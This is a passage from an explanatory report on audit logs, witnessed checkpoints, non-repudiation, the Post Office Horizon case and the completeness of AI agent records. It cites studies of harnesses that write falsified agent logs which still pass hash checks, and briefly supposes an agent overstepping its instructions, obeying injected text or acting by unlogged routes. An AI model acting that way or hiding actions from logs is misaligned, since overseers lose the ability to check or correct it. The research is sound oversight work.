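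The case supports public logging, because outsiders could find what the affected company had overlooked. The discovery also involved luck, since Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not.

Site owners, commercial monitoring services and volunteers all check the logs. Site owners are well placed to do this because only they know for certain which certificates they requested. Filippo Valsorda, who designed the log software Sunlight, describes such a log as a way for operators to stake their reputation, giving others time to check the entries, by hand if necessary.

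DeBlasio (2026), writing for Google's Chrome team in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, says that there are few incentives to operate a log and that ensuring enough capacity has been difficult for years. Chrome is planning a new type of certificate, the Merkle Tree Certificate, that would change who runs the logs. Slides from a 2025 conference, published by transparency.dev, summarise the design as "log first, then sign". The certificate authority puts the certificate in its own log, then collects cosignatures, and the browser receives an inclusion proof instead of just a promise of inclusion.

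Chrome will require a cosignature from the authority and another from a *mirror*, which keeps a full copy of the log. A different organisation has to run the mirror, so that one operator's failure can't hide a certificate from the people who monitor certificates. Chrome expects the authorities to run mirrors for one another, at least at first, so that there are enough of them. Google intends to invite experienced log operators to help launch the system in early 2027 and to open it to more authorities later that year.

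Public witnesses for other kinds of log are less advanced. Witness Network, a shared project, publishes lists of logs whose operators want witnesses, and witness operators load these lists automatically. Google runs witnesses for development and for staging, the final stage of testing, but is still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page similarly lists a production witness as "under construction" and gives no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says its monitoring doesn't page anyone if the witness fails.

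IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs, so capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle. None of these three operators yet offers a standard production service that a company could rely on to meet its own commitments, although Google invites anyone who needs guaranteed service to get in touch.

### Logs with few readers

A payments company can copy the mathematics of Certificate Transparency easily, but it lacks most of the conditions that make the system work.

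| Certificate Transparency | The payments log |
|---|---|
| Anyone can read the entries | The entries are confidential |
| Browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging | The bank pays refunds whether or not the company logs them |
| Site owners look for certificates they didn't request | Customers know where their refund should go, but can't see the log |
| Many unrelated readers can compare notes | A few readers, chosen by the company, may not know of each other |

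Confidentiality is the easiest problem to solve, because witnesses don't need to see entries. In Mih's design, the company keeps the log on its own machines and sends witnesses only checkpoints. Witnesses can still see how many entries the log has and how often the company issues checkpoints. The company declares a maximum interval between checkpoints, so witnesses notice if one is missing. However, a witness that holds only checkpoints can't replace a lost entry or help anyone search the log.

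The bank could enforce logging, as the browser does, by refusing any refund order without an inclusion proof and the agreed cosignatures. Lind could still redirect a refund, but he would have to put his change into a witnessed log before any money moved. This would delay each refund until the next checkpoint, which might be acceptable for refunds but not for card payments in a shop.

Customers could check the entries about themselves, as site owners do. The company could send each customer the entries about their own refund, with inclusion proofs, and the customer for refund 7731 would see that the card number was wrong. An inclusion proof can include the hash of a neighbouring entry, which lets the recipient test guesses about what that entry contains. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

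Having few readers can make comparison simpler. If the only readers are the bank, an outside auditor and the regulator, they can exchange roots by email once a month. They can also act as the witnesses, since Tessera supports private ones. If readers require cosignatures from all three, a split view is possible only if all three are dishonest. The company can't count its own witness towards the total, because Mih regards a witness run by the log's operator as just another copy.

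Crosby and Wallach imagined similar arrangements. Several organisations could share one logger, each auditing its own events and occasionally exchanging commitments with the others. Accounting firms could also run systems that audit their corporate clients' logs.

One user with several devices can check that they all see the same log. *VCT* (2026) describes a log of a user's conversations with an AI model in which the user's devices compare signed roots over an encrypted connection. If two devices hold different roots, the provider has shown them different histories. The user can't talk to the model until the comparison finishes, and all the devices may have to be online at once.

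PunkGo is a harder case because the person who owns the computer also controls the log. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrator privileges could stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree, and that detecting different versions of the log would require comparing roots outside the machine. PunkGo can export its roots for this purpose but doesn't yet have a system for comparing them.

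Readers of a private log also need to know that they are all seeing the same log. The payments company could keep two logs under different names and show one to the bank and the other to the regulator. Honest witnesses would confirm both, because neither log would contradict its own checkpoints. Mih accepts that witnessed checkpoints can't prove that a log is the operator's only one, and leaves it to other arrangements to tie the log to an accountable party. For the payments company, that could be a contract, given to every reader, that names one log, one signing key and one list of witnesses.

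## What non-repudiation proves about who did something

Witnessed checkpoints can show that entry 3 of the payments log, which records that Baran approved refund 7731, has not changed since the company committed to it, but not that Baran actually approved the refund. If he says somebody else used his account, the company needs *non-repudiation*, which is evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action or statement.

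### Three meanings of the word

Lawyers, cryptographers and security managers use the term differently.

In law, non-repudiation means that a person cannot successfully disown a signature. Anyone can deny signing a contract, but a court may not believe them after hearing about the signature and the circumstances. Someone who admits signing may still escape the consequences, for example because the other side threatened or deceived them.

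The cryptographic claim is only that whoever made this tag had the private key. It doesn't identify the person who used the key.

The administrative sense comes from AU-10, a control in NIST's catalogue of safeguards. The version in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* requires an organisation to provide "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on their behalf, performed certain actions, such as sending a message or approving information. An older version, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-10 NON-REPUDIATION*, required protection against someone "falsely denying" an action. Irrefutable evidence is a higher standard, which a digital signature alone rarely meets.

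Each organisation decides which actions AU-10 covers. At TAMU-CC, a Texas university, *AU-10 Non-Repudiation* covers any change, addition or deletion on systems that contain controlled or confidential information. The policy lists digital signatures and message receipts among the possible techniques.

All three senses differ from integrity, which concerns only whether the record has changed:

| Claim | What it means for entry 3 |
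|---|---|
| Integrity | The entry is the same as when the company recorded it |
| Cryptographic non-repudiation | Someone with Baran's private key signed it |
| Administrative non-repudiation | The company has evidence that Baran, or a program acting for him, approved the refund |
| Legal non-repudiation | A court would reject Baran's denial |

If all the managers share one login, a log can preserve every approval intact without identifying who gave any of them. Conversely, if the bank has kept a copy of one approval signed by Baran, it can use that copy as evidence against him even if the company has lost the rest of its log.

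### From a valid signature to a person

Suppose entry 3 carries a digital signature that verifies with Baran's public key. The conclusion that Baran approved the refund takes several more steps:

1. Someone with the matching private key signed this entry.
2. The key was Baran's, and only he could use it.
3. His device signed what he saw on the screen.
4. Nobody else was using his account.
5. The key was valid at the time.
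6. Therefore, Baran approved refund 7731.

Mathematics supports only step 1. The other premises concern people, offices and computers.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. If Baran's screen still showed the customer's card while his computer submitted Lind's new number for signing, he would have made a genuine signature himself without ever seeing what he signed.

A rough calculation shows how doubts add up. Suppose premises 2 to 5 each have a 98% chance of being true, independently of one another. The chance that all four are true is

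0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

If managers often use each other's unlocked computers, the chance that nobody else was using Baran's account might be only 70%. The result then falls to

0.98³ × 0.70 ≈ 0.66

Making the signature algorithm a billion times harder to forge would hardly change either number. Both numbers measure how reliable the argument is, which is different from how likely it is that Baran approved the refund, since he may have approved it even if he had shared his password.

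The premises stop being independent when one person can make several of them false. A privileged operator may be able to undermine them all:

| Premise | Why it may fail against a privileged operator |
|---|---|
| Only Baran could use the key | The operator created the key and may have a copy, or decides which key the system lists as Baran's |
| The device signed what he saw | The operator controls the software that displays refunds and submits them for signing |
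| Nobody else used his account | The operator can reset passwords and act through other people's accounts |
| The key was valid at the time | The operator controls the server's clock and the list of cancelled keys |

Nobody can tell from the signature itself that any of this has happened. A handwriting expert may notice hesitation in a forged signature, but a digital signature that Lind makes with Baran's key is as valid as one Baran makes.

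### Why a MAC cannot settle the dispute

With a MAC, the argument fails at the first step, because whoever can check a tag can also make it. Suppose the bank, which shares the company's key, produces a refund order with a correct tag, and the company denies sending it. Either party would have calculated the same tag, so

P(correct tag | the company made it) ÷ P(correct tag | the bank made it) = 1

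A ratio of 1 means that the tag gives a court no reason to prefer either explanation.

Special hardware can change this. If the bank's copy of the key is inside a device that can check tags but not make them, a correct tag does point to the company. The court then relies on the device and whoever set it up.

Some private messaging systems use MACs precisely so that a recipient can't prove to anyone else who sent a message.

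### Keeping the key away from the operator

A company can strengthen several of the premises by limiting what its administrators control.

*Hardware-held keys* make it harder for anyone else to use Baran's key. A smart card or USB security key can generate a private key internally and sign data without releasing it, so Lind can't copy it from a server. If the device also requires a PIN or a touch, someone has to be holding it. But the key must be generated inside the device. If the company generates keys on a server and loads them onto devices, an administrator could keep copies, just as Lind could keep the starting key of a log he set up.

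The card will still sign whatever the computer sends it. To support the premise about the screen, Baran would need a device with its own display that shows "£480 to card 6058" before he presses the button.

*Separate key custody* means that the people who run the system don't also control its keys, and it has to cover the list that matches public keys to names. If Lind manages that list, he can register a different key as Baran's and doesn't need Baran's card. The company could have another department or an outside certification authority manage the list. It could also record every new registration in a witnessed log, where Baran could look for keys he never requested.

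Trusted time-stamps help establish whether a key was valid when it was used. Suppose Baran loses his card on Thursday and the company cancels the key. Whoever finds the card could sign an approval and date it Tuesday. If an outside authority time-stamps every approval as soon as Baran signs it, a checker can accept the real approvals from Tuesday and reject any that lack a time-stamp from before the loss. This also makes it harder for Baran to disown an approval he regrets by later reporting the card missing, though he could still claim that somebody borrowed it on Tuesday and put it back.

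Strict custody is inconvenient because nobody else can approve refunds with Baran's card when he is ill. He may be tempted to leave the card and PIN with a colleague, but then a signature made with the card would no longer be good evidence that Baran approved the refund. The company can avoid this by giving his deputy a separate key.

### Who should have to prove it

Even with these precautions, in some disputes the signature will verify, the signer will deny making it, and nobody will be able to establish what happened, so whoever bears the burden of proof will lose.

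The argument for placing the burden on the signer is that the signer had the key. Baran could keep his card safe and report its loss, while the bank had no way to supervise him. If he could escape responsibility just by suggesting that someone had hacked his computer, the bank would need further proof for every order, and signatures would be much less useful. Bearing the risk also gives signers a reason to be careful.

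The argument for placing the burden of proof on the relying party begins with handwritten signatures. In common-law countries, a party that relies on a disputed signature normally has to prove it is genuine. Digital signatures don't make it any easier for the supposed signer to prove that he didn't sign. Baran may have no idea how an intruder got into his computer, and the evidence may be on machines he can't examine. The relying party often chose the technology too, and can spread the cost of occasional fraud across many customers.

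British payment law mostly takes the second approach. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment and that no technical fault affected it. The provider's record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

Neither rule suits every dispute, because the relying party sometimes runs the system. If the bank relies on an order signed with the company's key, it can reasonably expect the company to explain what went wrong, since the bank controls none of the company's machines. But if the company accuses Baran, there is very little reason to make him prove his innocence, because the company runs his computer, the list of keys and the log. The company should have to produce evidence about all three, and Baran should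 have to account for his card and PIN.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt. A legal presumption that its computers worked properly can make that much easier.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

From around 2000, the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

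About 550 claimants, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) established that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit and delete branch transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, some inserted transactions could look as if someone in the branch had entered them. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote changes were possible.

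Subpostmasters could see much less. Horizon did not alert them to the bugs that caused false shortfalls. They could use branch reports to explain some discrepancies, but others were difficult or impossible to trace without knowledge of the central systems. Fujitsu held a fuller archive of transactions, and subpostmasters depended on the Post Office to obtain records from it.

In the Post Office litigation, the High Court found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), wrote in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the main lesson was the importance of "advancing a realistic case" with careful expert and factual evidence.

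The judgment came years too late for many subpostmasters. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was jailed in 2010 after being convicted of stealing about £74,000 that Horizon showed as missing. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find faults in the system.

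The prosecutions relied on the same chain of reasoning as the case against Baran, and it was weak at several points. A transaction under a branch's name did not prove that anyone in the branch had entered it. The bugs could also make the accounts differ from what staff had typed in. The accusing organisation and its supplier controlled most of the evidence that could have revealed either problem.

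The judgment concerned how Horizon worked, and it does not establish that Fujitsu's staff deliberately framed anyone. But their ability to change accounts mattered because, when a shortfall in the records is the only evidence of theft, the prosecution has to exclude other explanations for the shortfall, and the Post Office was wrongly denying one of them.

### English law on computer evidence in 2026

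English law once required some proof that a computer was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded statements in computer-produced documents unless the party relying on them could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document.

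In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it worked.

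Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for challenging this presumption is low in principle. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Subpostmasters had no access to Horizon's central systems.

The presumption was still in force in March 2026. The Ministry had asked for views on it in January 2025, acknowledging that Horizon had led to hundreds of wrongful convictions. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records peers debating an amendment to bring back section 69 in February 2026. One speaker said that a lone defendant could not take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box".

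Baroness Chakrabarti returned with a redrafted amendment on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression from a meeting with the minister that she intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge a computer's records "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged", Parallel Parliament records.

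The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force since October, later revised the rules on case management, witnesses and trials. Apparently, none of those revisions deals with the reliability of computer evidence.

The Ministry warns that restoring the old law, section 69, could now make it apply to every text message, email and social media post. Computer evidence is also common in fraud and sexual offence cases, and in driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. The Ministry therefore proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device records, such as photographs and messages between people.

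An audit log doesn't fit neatly into either category. It records what people did, but a program produces the entries and attaches the names. If reform depended on this distinction, lawyers would probably argue over how to classify audit logs.

Section 69 also would not have fully addressed privileged access, because a computer can work correctly while an authorised engineer inserts a transaction into someone else's account. Proof that the computer worked would not help Baran show that Lind could act in his name. He would need to know who else had access to the system and what they did with it, which is closer to what Kidron was asking for.

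### How signatures age

A genuine signature can also become weaker evidence years later. If mathematicians find a way to calculate private keys from public ones, anyone who knows the method can put a valid signature on a false document and backdate it. Baran's real approval would still verify, but so would a forgery, so he could plausibly deny signing either.

A time-stamp from before the method failed preserves the difference. Here is how the evidence for entry 3 could survive two failures, with invented dates:

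| Evidence | Made in | Method | Someone can forge it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran's signature | 2026 | A | 2031 |
| First time-stamp, covering the entry and signature | 2026 | B | 2036 |
| Renewed time-stamp, covering all of the above | 2034 | C | Not yet |

A checker in 2040 works backwards. Method C is still secure, so the entry, the signature and the first time-stamp all existed in 2034. Nobody could forge a time-stamp made with method B in 2034, so the first time-stamp is genuine and the signature existed in 2026. Nobody could forge a signature made with method A in 2026, so someone with Baran's key made the signature.

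In general, let f₀ be the date when someone can first forge the original signature, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the dates of the time-stamps, which become forgeable at f₁, f₂ and so on. The evidence survives if

t₁ < f₀, t₂ < f₁, t₃ < f₂, …

and the latest time-stamp is still secure. If the company misses one of these deadlines, a later time-stamp can't repair the gap, because it could just as well cover a forgery. The hash functions also have to remain secure until the company renews them, and the company should store the certificate for Baran's key and proof that it was valid in 2026.

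Nobody can be sure of the failure dates, because someone who discovers a weakness may keep it secret. The relevant date is when anyone could first exploit the weakness, not when the public found out.

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), each company announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, it had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and did not mention signatures, so their statement is no reason to reject any particular signature. They also said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

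The announcement still shows the problem with dates. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and the companies are not disclosing exactly when they found them. If a common signature method later turned out to be affected, a checker would not know precisely when signatures made with it had become doubtful. The safest course would be to trust only signatures time-stamped well before the announcement.

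Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. For an organisation with years of signed logs, such a move protects only new entries. Old entries need new time-stamps made with a method that is still secure.

A newer method is not always safer, either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack does not currently affect any production system, but a company that had chosen HAWK for its archive would have had to start again. For records that have to last for decades, two time-stamps that rely on different mathematics are a sensible precaution.

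A checkpoint that an outside auditor has held since 2026 also helps, because it would expose a forged approval added to that year's log, regardless of the signature method.

### An AI agent acting under a person's account

AU-10 treats a person and a "process acting on behalf of an individual" alike. The difference hardly matters for a scheduled program that sends the same report every night, because the program follows fixed instructions. It matters much more for an AI agent, which chooses many of its own actions.

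Suppose Baran lets an agent handle refunds under £500 through his account, with access to his key. The signature on entry 3 verifies, and there are at least four possible explanations:

- Baran read the refund and approved it himself.
- The agent approved it, as Baran had instructed.
- The agent approved it even though his instructions didn't allow that.
- Someone put misleading text in the refund request, and the agent acted on it.

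In every case, the signature identifies the key but not whether Baran or the agent used it. Baran's responsibility could be quite different depending on which of them did. An employer might discipline him for approving a suspicious refund himself, but might have more reason to examine the agent's design if the agent had ignored his instructions.

Sharing the key also weakens the evidence for what Baran does personally. If his card requires a touch for each signature, the agent can't work unattended. If the company removes that requirement to let the agent run, a signature no longer shows that anyone was holding the card, even for refunds Baran approved himself.

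The company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account and key. Baran's signature then points to Baran again, provided the agent can't use his key. To connect the agent's actions to him, the company needs separate evidence of what he authorised, such as a signed instruction with a spending limit and expiry date, or an approval tied to the details of one refund.

What the agent's signature proves also depends on who has custody of the key. An AI model usually doesn't hold a key. The *harness*, the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it, signs the agent's actions, and anyone who controls the harness may be able to sign an action that the agent never initiated. If Lind administers the harness, a valid signature from the agent's key doesn't rule out Lind as the signer.

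## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints protect an entry once a program has added it to the log. They can't show that the entry was true or that the program recorded every event. Checking either requires an independent record of the same events.

### Integrity, accuracy and completeness

A log has *integrity* if its entries have not changed since the logging program wrote them, and *accuracy* if they were true at that time. It has *completeness* if it contains every event that it should. Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold, as in these versions of the payments log:

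| What fails | What happened | Result of checking the chain and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The program correctly recorded that Lind changed the card, and someone later replaced Lind's name with Osei's | Mismatch |
| Accuracy | Lind changed the card through Osei's account, so the program recorded Osei's name | Pass |
| Completeness | A faulty setting stopped the program from recording administrators' changes, so Baran's approval directly follows Osei's refund | Pass |

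A company could sign an inaccurate or incomplete log and send an auditor a checkpoint every minute, and the log would still pass every later check. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests of Agent Flight Recorder, but they list completeness as a non-goal because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

Inaccurate entries need not involve dishonesty, as the bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system showed.

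An international standard for financial auditing similarly separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event), as Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. To test completeness, auditors start from independent evidence, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. Checking each entry against its receipt would never reveal a sale that nobody entered.

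An entry can also be present but lack necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an AI agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. The paper therefore measures both how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. If entry 2 read only "Lind changed refund 7731", it would count fully on the first measure but wouldn't show where the money went.

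### Entries lost in a crash

A log can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a program that decides whether an AI agent may take each action and adds every decision to a hash chain in a database. If the program returns "allow" and the database crashes before saving the record, the agent still acts, but the recovered chain is missing that record. Every remaining link is intact, as it would be if an intruder had removed the record from the end of the chain.

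Under some settings, a database reports a record as saved shortly before it reaches the disk, because this is faster. Shaw crashed the database five times under such a setting. It lost seven decisions that the program had already sent out, at least one in each run, and every chain still passed its check. Shaw could detect the losses only because the test clients kept their own list of the answers they had received.

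Shaw's main design waits until the record is safely on disk before it returns a decision, and returns no decision if it can't save the record. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the chain. Waiting for the disk slows the program down. On a laptop, it could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer.

It also produces the opposite discrepancy. In those runs, 287 requests got no answer although the chain held a decision for them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that gives up waiting may refuse the action, so an "allow" entry can accurately record the decision but doesn't prove that the action took place.

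The guarantee covers only actions that the agent submits to the program for a decision. An action that bypasses the program leaves no entry in the log.

### Why one party's log cannot establish compliance

Suppose the payments company lets an AI agent issue refunds, and claims that a manager approved every refund the agent issued in March. The agent's log contains two refunds, a and b, both with valid approvals. At least two histories fit that log:

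| | Refunds the agent issued | Refunds in its log | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a and b, both approved | a and b | Yes |
| History 2 | a and b, both approved, and c, unapproved | a and b | No |

Zhao and colleagues prove that no rule which reads only such a log can certify the claim. They make the following assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take.
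- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder really gave it.
- A checking rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A *sound* rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

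Let L₁ and L₂ be the logs in the two histories, and let f be the rule. The logs are identical, so

L₁ = L₂, and therefore f(L₁) = f(L₂)

The rule has to give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

The same construction works for any log the agent's team might produce, because a history with one more violation, which the team left out, could have produced the same log. A sound rule that uses only this log can therefore never return "supported". Signing the log, chaining it or anchoring it outside the company does not change this, because refund c was never recorded in it. The argument also applies to approvals that only the agent's own software records, since the log could look the same if no manager had given them.

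Refuting the claim that every refund was approved takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated exception refutes it, whereas supporting it requires evidence that would have exposed any exception. For example, the claim is false if an independent record shows that the agent issued refund c and a complete log of approvals, kept by another independent writer, contains none for it. This holds however many other records are missing, but the approvals log must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval for c might be in the missing part.

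The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agent's team can omit an action without changing anyone else's records. If every refund has to go through a bank that records it, history 2 leaves a trace and the proof no longer applies.

Soundness is also a demanding standard, because it allows no errors. Auditors ordinarily accept good evidence that falls short of proof. An auditor who had tested the agent's software thoroughly could reasonably believe that its log was complete, but that confidence would come from knowing the software, and rereading the log would not increase it.

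The assumption that the audited party never invents an entry is generous. Without it, more histories would fit the log, so the log would still be inconclusive. Refutations based on the log would also be weaker. If Lind could insert a false refund into the agent's log to make someone else look careless, he might have invented an apparent violation there. It is safer to base a refutation on independent records alone.

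### Four emails at the gateway, three in the log

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That claim is too vague to check, so the researchers replace it with a narrower one about emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Before the agent sent each one, a signed-in person had to approve a *grant*, a permission naming the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

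Three records bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, a separate server records the grants, and the mail gateway records every delivery. The evidence for four emails is as follows:

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant three seconds before the agent sent the email | Complied |
| tx-23 | The gateway shows the delivery, and the agent's log shows a confirmation in its own chat window, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violated the policy |
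| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the grant log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | The gateway shows the delivery, but the agent's log and the grant log contain nothing about it | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. The policy required a grant, and there wasn't one. The user may still have wanted the email sent, since the chat window recorded a confirmation under their account.

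Reporting tx-31 as a violation as well would be a mistake. The surviving records contain no grant for it, but someone may have approved one during the hour lost from the grant log. An auditor can report that loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

An agent's signed, hash-chained log passes its check but records three emails, while the email gateway records four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its software didn't log, or the log may have lost the entry. A person may also have used the account, in which case the agent's log is complete. The counts alone can't show whether the agent's log is complete; that requires another record that identifies the sender. The gateway could provide that record in future by logging which program sent each email.

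Even so, the gateway's log is useful, because an auditor with only the agent's log would not have known to ask about a fourth email.

### Testing the records that agent software keeps

An AI agent's harness usually writes the log of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an outsider can check such a record. None of the 16 agent frameworks it first examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself.

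A language model made these judgements by reading each framework's source code and quoting the relevant lines. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the remaining one. Human annotators checked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample did not include this question.

The researchers then ran 14 programming tasks twice on each of five harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4. They did another 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

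In a separate test, they added a hash chain to the record of one harness, aider, and modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because aider had hashed the false version from the beginning.

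A careful reader might still notice something wrong. To test this, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. They gave readers the originals and the altered copies separately, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
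| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it was suspicious of everything. Even Claude's 5% would be a problem in practice. If one record in 100 had been altered, the share of its warnings that were correct would be

(0.01 × 0.49) ÷ (0.01 × 0.49 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

The researchers deliberately refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Readers would probably catch clumsier changes more often, and newer models may catch more of the subtle ones. But if a record reads naturally with or without a passage, even a perfect reader cannot tell that the passage is missing.

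The three models were much better at understanding what had gone wrong in the code than at judging their own evidence. Claude identified the fault in 91% of the first set of runs, but it overestimated the share of its quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 percentage points. The other two models overestimated that share by 46 and 55 points. An investigator could therefore get a correct diagnosis from a model along with a misleading account of how well the record supports it.

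### Gaps that nobody intended

Dai and colleagues also found gaps in records that they had not altered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also saves neither when it rejects a call for containing an unsupported option.

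In the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, of which 37, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived in groups, 14 contained an unacceptable option, and two remain unexplained. Everything in the records was true, and nothing in them suggested that any calls were missing.

Whether these records were incomplete depends on what they were for. SWE-agent rejected at least 35 of the calls, so a list of executed commands could properly omit them. Someone investigating what the model had tried to do would need them, particularly if a rejected call was dangerous. The researchers compared a total of 365 unaltered records with an outside record and judged 33 misleading, 31 of which SWE-agent had written.

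A gap in the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had more serious consequences. According to Microsoft, these records reference the files and other resources that Copilot used to answer a request. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing one of its products when he noticed that some records lacked these references. He wrote in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that the problem could occur by chance.

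Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman described the log as empty, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* refers to file access without an audit log entry. heise online's news report *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's storage service, were incomplete. The more specific descriptions suggest that Copilot logged the conversation but not the file, so an investigator couldn't use the entry to find out who had read a confidential document.

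Microsoft rated the problem "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. According to Pistachio, Microsoft said three days earlier that it had no plans to tell customers. Heise online reported that the security researcher Michael Bargury had described the problem at a conference in August 2024. Companies that relied on these logs during that year may therefore have gaps in their records that they don't know about, and the fix can't restore details that Copilot never recorded.

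Copilot Studio, a related Microsoft product for building AI agents, had a similar problem soon afterwards. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that in late August and September 2025 it did not log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, including changes to who could use an agent and whether its conversations were recorded. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in November two were sometimes missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft told Knowles's team that it could not reproduce the problem.

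Customers cannot edit Microsoft's logs, but this did not help them because the missing details were never recorded. Korman and Knowles both found the gaps by checking the log for actions they had just taken. Any organisation can do the same by carrying out test actions and checking that each one appears, though this shows only that the log captured the tests.

### Comparing the log with a second writer's record

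A *second writer* is a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. For their experiments, Dai and colleagues built a separate program that recorded all messages between the harness and the AI model, every process that started, and every file that changed. They call this record a ledger.

They then compared the harness's record with the ledger. Passages found only in the ledger are omissions from the record, and passages found only in the record are inventions or rewrites. Software makes the comparison by matching text, so it doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. It needs 15 to 26 lines of code for each record format, plus a list of passages that a harness may legitimately add.

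The comparison detected the falsehood in all 28 of the records whose hash chains had passed. The strongest evidence comes from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, because the researchers fixed every rule before those records existed:

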